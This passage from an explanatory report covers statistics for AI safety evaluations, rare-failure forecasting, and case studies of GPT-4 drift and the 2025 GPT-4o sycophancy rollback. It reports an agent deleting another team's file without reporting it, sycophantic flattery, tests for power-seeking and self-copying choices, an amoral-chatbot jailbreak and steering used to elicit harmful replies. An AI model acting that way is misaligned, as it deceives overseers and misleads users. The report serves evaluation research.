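$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

where $B$ is the variance between items and $W$ is the average variance within an item, which comes from the luck of the draw. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average.

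Suppose a test has 200 items with $B$ = 0.06 and $W$ = 0.03, which corresponds to an average violation rate of about 10%. The standard error is √(0.09/200), or 2.1 percentage points, with one run per item, and √(0.063/200), or 1.8 points, with ten. The 1,800 extra runs help very little because repetition reduces only the $W$ term. Even infinitely many runs per item would leave a standard error of 1.7 points.

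If the tester used the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different items, the standard error would be √(0.09/2000), or 0.67 points. New items are a much better use of money for estimating an overall rate, provided that someone can write them. A common mistake is to run 200 items ten times each and compute the standard error as if all 2,000 runs were independent, which gives 0.67 points instead of the correct 1.8.

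Results from several wordings of one request are not independent, because a model that complies with one wording is likely to comply with others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends treating them as a cluster. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

### Comparing the same items before and after a change

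Repeated runs are far more valuable when the tester wants to know whether a system has changed. Suppose the tester runs the same 200 items in March and again in April, and subtracts each item's March rate from its April rate. If the system is unchanged, each item's true rate cancels out, so the differences between items no longer matter. Only the scatter within items remains, once for each month:

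$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{nK}}$$

The standard error of the difference is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points, with one run per item and 0.55 points with ten. The nine extra runs make the comparison about three times as precise, though they hardly improved the estimate of the rate. A tester who compared the two monthly averages as if they came from different items would get a standard error of 2.5 points from the same data.

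If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, a change must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That is 4.9 points with one run per item and 1.5 points with ten, assuming the change is roughly the same size on every item.

Real updates seldom affect items so evenly. An update may fix some items and break others, and this spread in the true changes is a third source of variance that extra runs don't reduce. In a 198-item example of this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 13.2 to 7.5 points. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the random variation in the model's answers. This applies to a company that wants to know whether its assistant now behaves differently on its 200 refund cases. If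 the company wants to predict the effect on all future customers, it also has to include the spread of the changes.

Pairing also reduces the judge's effect on the comparison. If the same judge labels both months with the same prompt, much of the effect of its strictness cancels out in the difference, but the effect of its inconsistency does not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check, running the whole comparison on two samples from one unchanged model. If the method reports a change there, it is faulty.

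### When there are few items

The interval of two standard errors to each side relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred observations. In their simulations of tests with known true rates, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also did poorly.

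The usual formula for a confidence interval clearly fails when violations are rare. If an assistant breaks its rule in 1 of 20 independent runs of one item, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a violation rate can't be negative. With no violations in 20 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant never breaks the rule.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code. The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 violation in 20 runs, and zero to 16.1% for none in 20. Twenty runs without a violation are therefore compatible with an assistant that breaks its rule in one conversation out of seven.

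## From a few thousand test runs to millions of uses: estimating rare failures

Suppose the refund assistant goes through 300 independent test runs, each on a different request picked at random from real customers' messages, and never pays a forbidden refund. Its true violation rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

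$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and an assistant with a 1% violation rate would pay 10,000 forbidden refunds in a million conversations. (The Wilson interval for the same data ends at 1.3%, because it leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.)

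Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs. Angell and colleagues point out that even at that rate, a service handling a million queries a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

If the judge misses one violation in ten, the bound rises only from 1% to 1.1%. But if it wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000, it would flag about 300 of the three million runs, and someone would have to read them all.

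Three hundred runs of a single request would give a bound for that request only.

### How precise is a published cheating rate?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

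Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal calls it a share of scenarios, which can't be right, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario. He reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but he doesn't say how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The scores of 4.1% and 62.8% are not multiples of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably had more than one variant.

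The total number of runs is therefore unclear, but the published confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If the other scores are about as precise as scores from 125 independent runs, the Wilson interval is roughly 0.1% to 4.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 54% to 71% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two models clearly differ. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% is much less certain, although comparing those models scenario by scenario might settle it.

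The average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheats in one run out of five in one scenario, and never in the other 24, has an average rate of exactly 0.8%, but a company whose own use resembles that scenario should expect a rate nearer 20%.

The small number of scenarios is another limit. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all tasks and an agent had never cheated in any of them, it could still routinely cheat on up to about 11% of tasks. (The rule of three gives 12%, which is slightly too high for so small a sample.) The scenarios are not a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to measure hazards. The tracker is useful for comparing models, but multiplying its rates by a million would not predict how often agents will cheat in ordinary work.

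Missed cases may lower such figures further. UK AISI used a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Measuring how close each query comes to failing

A pass-or-fail test that runs each query once usually can't distinguish a query that fails once in a hundred runs from one that fails once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use such differences in failure rate to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

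They start from the elicitation probability, which is their name for the violation rate of a single query. They measured it in three ways:

- The cheapest is to choose one specific harmful sentence in advance and compute the probability that the model writes it. This needs no sampling, because the model's token probabilities multiply to give the answer, but it misses every other way of wording the same harmful content.
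- A variant looks only at the most informative word in that sentence and computes its probability given the words before it. The resulting probabilities are higher, but they matter only if an attacker can make the model continue from a chosen opening.
- The most realistic and most expensive way is to sample many replies and count how many contain the keyword.

They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries grows. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches:

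$$P\left[\,p_{\text{elicit}}(x) \ge Q_p(n)\,\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

If a tester picks a query $x$ at random, there is a one-in-$n$ chance that its elicitation probability is at least $Q_p(n)$. A test of 1,000 queries gives rough direct estimates of $Q_p(100)$ and $Q_p(1{,}000)$. For a service that will receive 100,000 queries, the tester needs $Q_p(100{,}000)$, which the test is too small to estimate directly.

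### The extreme-value argument

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the probability and can be any real number, so any extrapolated score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

The argument then relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem holds that, for many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard shapes once it has been suitably rescaled. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. If the scores belong to the Gumbel type, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ falls off exponentially at the high end, and its logarithm is close to a straight line:

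$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is the slope, which is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores, and $b$ is the intercept. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

so every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount. (The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in this formula, which does not follow from the line above it.) The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

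For the probabilities themselves, this means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log Q_p(n)$ by a constant factor below 1. Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast keeps applying that factor:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
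|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A single run of each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failure at all.

From the extended line Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

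$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Multiplying together each query's probability of a harmless reply gives the chance that every reply is harmless. Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each, and dropped any that already contained the keyword. They measured the elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and the two base models behind them, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries, and checked the forecasts against much larger sets.

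Their comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that the negative logarithms of the probabilities are log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
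| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. The paper also reports that 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A tester can't tell in advance which forecasts will be that far off, and the researchers leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

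Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the new method's average worst-query error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal method barely improved. For behaviour frequency, the extra data made the log-normal method worse, presumably because most of the added queries are ordinary and influence the fit more than the extremes do. The log-normal method also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

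In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each reply for the keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctly predicted when it would pass 50% in 75% of cases. At 100 replies per query, testing 1,000 queries requires 100,000 replies. That is far fewer than the three million clean runs that the rule of three requires for a bound of one in a million, but it gives only an estimate, with no guaranteed level of confidence.

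The other main experiment dealt with ordinary companies rather than attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers tested whether any of them led the model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. For single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

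### Where a forecast can go wrong

All of these tests drew the small set and the large set from the same pool of queries, but real users' queries may differ from that pool. A forecast based on polite refund requests applies only to polite requests. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Queries from different users may also be copies of each other. If someone posts a prompt that works, thousands of people may send it within a day, and a model that treats queries as independent does not account for this.

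The extrapolation also requires the line to stay straight beyond the last measured point. The paper's argument for the Gumbel shape rests partly on an analogy with how smoothly models improve during training, and the theorem allows two other shapes. If the tail were heavier, the line would underestimate the risk. In the experiment that sampled whole replies, many but not all of the curves approximately followed the expected line.

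A separate kind of failure could make the fitted line's predictions completely wrong. If the assistant's refusals fail only in a language that one customer in 50,000 uses, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 2% chance of including such a customer. In the other 98% of tests, the line is fitted only to data from languages in which refusals work.

Even when the shape is right, a forecast from ten data points is imprecise. In the worked example above, the one-in-1,000 level depends on the single highest query, so it could easily have come out at about one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

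Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested. Forecasts at that scale are therefore less well supported than those within the tested range.

A forecast applies only to the system tested, so the tester has to measure the elicitation probabilities again whenever the system changes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment too, which would let a company update the forecast as real queries arrive.

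### Making rare replies common enough to count

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of measuring each query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make it by activation steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards harmful replies. Counting those replies directly would grossly overstate the risk, so they weight each one by how much less likely it is under the original model:

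$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ replies from the unsafe version, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not, and the fraction is the reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose a query has only one possible harmful reply, with probability 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the unsafe version. Each appearance counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate averages 1/5 × 1/2,000, which is the original 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

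The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match brute-force estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes writes a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never writes, most estimates will be too low. To keep the two versions close, the researchers can mix the versions' token probabilities, or have the unsafe version write only the opening of a reply and the original write the rest.

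Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API can't apply this method, but one of the results is still relevant to it. In single runs or small samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per query, it had given harmful replies to more. A model that looks safer in a small test may therefore have more queries with a small chance of failure.

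### Replaying real conversations before release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI test a candidate model on conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off before one of the old model's replies, and have the candidate write that reply instead. They can then count unwanted behaviours in the new replies and search for kinds that nobody had thought to test. Because the conversations are real, the mix of requests is realistic, and there are fewer signs of a test that might change how the candidate behaves.

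OpenAI can also check the forecasts by measuring the same behaviours in real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a behaviour would become more or less common. That figure covers only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size.

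Tests still cannot measure how often very rare failures occur. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at one case in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take 600,000 replies without a failure. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would still produce 5,000 failures daily.

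Replay's second weakness, which more conversations would not fix, is that the users were responding to the old model. If the candidate refuses a refund in new words, the replay does not show how the customer would have argued back, and a manipulative customer's next message is often the one that matters. Attackers in the old conversations were also targeting the old model's weaknesses.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead. The WildChat results predicted the real failure rates in OpenAI's production data surprisingly well. A company with its own refund assistant may not need a substitute. If its privacy rules allow, it can replay last month's customer conversations with a new model before switching to it.

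## Two OpenAI updates: GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

In the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 thought it had become worse since its release in March, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1, which left little randomness. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with those figures.

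The revised version of the study covers eight tasks. On one of them, visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. Its results on the other seven were:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
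| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions for a Wikipedia search agent | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on the prime test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered rose from 2% to 8%.

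Sampling variance explains little of the difference between versions. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, but only 2.8% changed when the researchers ran the March version twice, and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. A small change in score can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

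### A prime test with no composites

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), soon objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the study's original maths test were prime. Without checking whether any number was prime, a program would score 100% if it always answered "yes" and zero if it always answered "no".

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so its last digit did not show that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

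The revised study added 500 composites of its own, and GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score clearly reflects guesswork, since that version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two percentages it adds total 98.7%.) The March score is no better than a check of the last digit could achieve, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. A solver that called those composite and every other number prime would score about 84%.

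The two groups also read the March version's written reasoning differently. For 19997, it listed the primes to check as divisors and then stated that none divides the number. Chen and colleagues inspected eight such answers, found the logic mostly sound, and noted that seven reached the right conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model only pretended to check, because it never wrote out a division, but they accepted that the line between real and pretended checking is unclear.

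The result on the happy-number task, which the first version of the study did not include, is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. The March version was right 83.6% of the time when instructed to reason step by step and 27.0% of the time without that instruction. The June version scored 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without it. It did not follow the instruction, and its replies averaged 10 characters, down from 2,163 in March.

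### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that capability differs from behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months, so the company does not repeat it for an update. Fine-tuning afterwards is much cheaper, happens regularly, and strongly affects how the model responds to a particular prompt. A model can therefore keep an ability that an old prompt no longer brings out. To show that the June version had lost the ability to count happy numbers, a tester would have to try many prompts and find none that made it reason.

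The programming task is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent each reply straight to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the whole reply invalid, and the share of replies that ran fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the original study for not checking whether the code inside the marks was correct. Chen and colleagues later removed everything that was not code, and 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs then passed. That gain of nine problems out of 50 could be chance, but the drop of 21 problems in the unedited replies is far too large to be.

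The two results are useful to different people. A programmer copying code from a chat window would have found the June version at least as good as the March one, but a company whose software ran the replies automatically would have seen nine in ten fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can hurt users as much as a real loss of ability, because their prompts and software stop working. A refund assistant could fail in the same way if it started to write "Refused." where the payment system expects "refused", even if its decisions were as good as before.

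Strict scoring can exaggerate such a change. In another of the study's tests, GPT-4 had to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but began the answer with a capital letter. Formatting problems also help to explain why the older March version scored 1.2% in the Wikipedia task. It sometimes found the right answer, but the software around it could not read the reply.

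The change in refusals is easier to interpret, because the researchers labelled those replies by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June and resisted a well-known jailbreak better. The jailbreak wrapped each question in a story about an amoral chatbot, and the share of questions that GPT-4 answered under it fell from 78% to 31%. For GPT-3.5, the share fell only from 100% to 96%. A company that tested only its code-writing software would have judged the June version of GPT-4 to be worse and missed its improvement at refusing harmful requests.

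### A comparison of dated versions

OpenAI offered the March and June snapshots side by side through its API, so the study compared two named versions and does not show that either changed without notice. Software that called the March snapshot by name would have kept its March behaviour until OpenAI retired that snapshot, which at the time happened after a few months. Later papers have blurred the distinction between a new version and an unannounced change. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any version change.

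A tester has to query the same model name repeatedly to catch a silent update. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT for several months. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, and results across the tests then stayed fairly stable until another shift between June and July. These abrupt changes suggest that OpenAI replaced the model at particular times, though the update dates are inferred from the scores.

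Two isolated results are much weaker evidence of a provider change. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggest that the provider changed its systems without announcing it. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so random variation between runs explains the failure just as well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

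On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users quickly complained that the new version praised them excessively. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes more serious effects, with the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

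OpenAI trains its updates with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

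An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If the main signal started with all the weight and two changes each took 20 points from it, either change would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would make the flattering reply win.

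In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked. This is probably right for the April update but does not explain sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive training stages in open models and did not find preference training to be the main cause of any of them.

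### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were working on related problems. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

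OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one. Those users seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in these tests, and the new reward signal used the same kind of data. Training had pushed the model towards replies that people rate highly, so the high ratings are unsurprising. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

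In OpenAI's account, the only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model before release. Some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly part of their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe a clearer warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

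OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT had used the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update properly because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail.

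The version OpenAI restored had the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The March update was one of these. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing the update's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality. It would do this even if the evidence came from proxy measurements or expert judgement, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to publish the known limitations of small updates.

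The two cases needed different remedies. In 2023, outsiders could test both versions of GPT-4 but disagreed about what the scores meant. Adding composite numbers and separating the code from its formatting settled much of that disagreement. In 2025, OpenAI had no score for the behaviour that changed, so repeating its existing tests would not have revealed the problem. It needed a new test, and the testers' vague unease was the best clue to what that test should measure.

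### Sycophancy in later models

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them. OpenAI published such results for GPT-5 that August, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader scored the offline test, part of the improvement there could be because GPT-5 was fitted to that grader, so the results from real users are more convincing.

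The independent audit by Kirgis and colleagues also found an improvement, but ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter the simulated user than to push back. The test conversations involved delusions and conspiracy theories, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

In August 2025, the GPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In a second test in early October, it showed roughly the opposite. An update to ChatGPT's default model probably accounts for at least part of this change. OpenAI's addendum to the system card compares the model's 15 August version with one launched on 3 October, and describes an update meant to improve its replies to people in distress.

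OpenAI now labels updates to ChatGPT's default model by month. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on the August 2026 update, distinguishes the new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT from the July version of the same name, which OpenAI kept in its coding product. The report has no section on sycophancy. The closest measure is a test for emotional reliance with simulated users, in which 96.1% of the new model's replies were acceptable, compared with 98.9% of the June model's.

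On a similar test about self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies in its experiments with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy. The release is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good. The offline test was deliberately difficult, and its error rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of that traffic, so an experiment with real users could easily miss an increase in bad replies to them.

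The industry shows little sign of steady progress on sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and the way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 and Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10. These scores come from different tests, so they do not show which company's models flatter least.

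A high sycophancy score does not necessarily mean that users make worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, in which the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this effect shrank and people found the chatbot slightly less useful. OpenAI's A/B testers, by contrast, had preferred the more flattering model, so people's reactions to flattery may depend on the task and how the flattery is expressed.

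Sycophancy tests can also repeat the mistake of the original prime test, on which a program that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. Many of them have the user insist on something false and count how often the model gives in, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added cases in which the model's first answer was wrong and the user or a reliable source supplied the right one. Models that gave in more often to users also tended to accept more from reliable sources, so training against sycophancy may simply make a model less likely to change its answer, even when that answer is wrong. A refund assistant should refuse a customer who wrongly insists that the return deadline has not passed, but it should correct itself when the customer points out that it has misread the date.

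## Changes that left the weights alone: Claude in 2025 and 2026

In both of OpenAI's cases, the company had released a new version of the model. A provider can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering the servers that run it or the software around it. Anthropic has published accounts of one episode of each kind. In August and September 2025, faults on its servers made some Claude replies worse. In March and April 2026, changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, had a similar effect.

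### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this system that overlapped in time.

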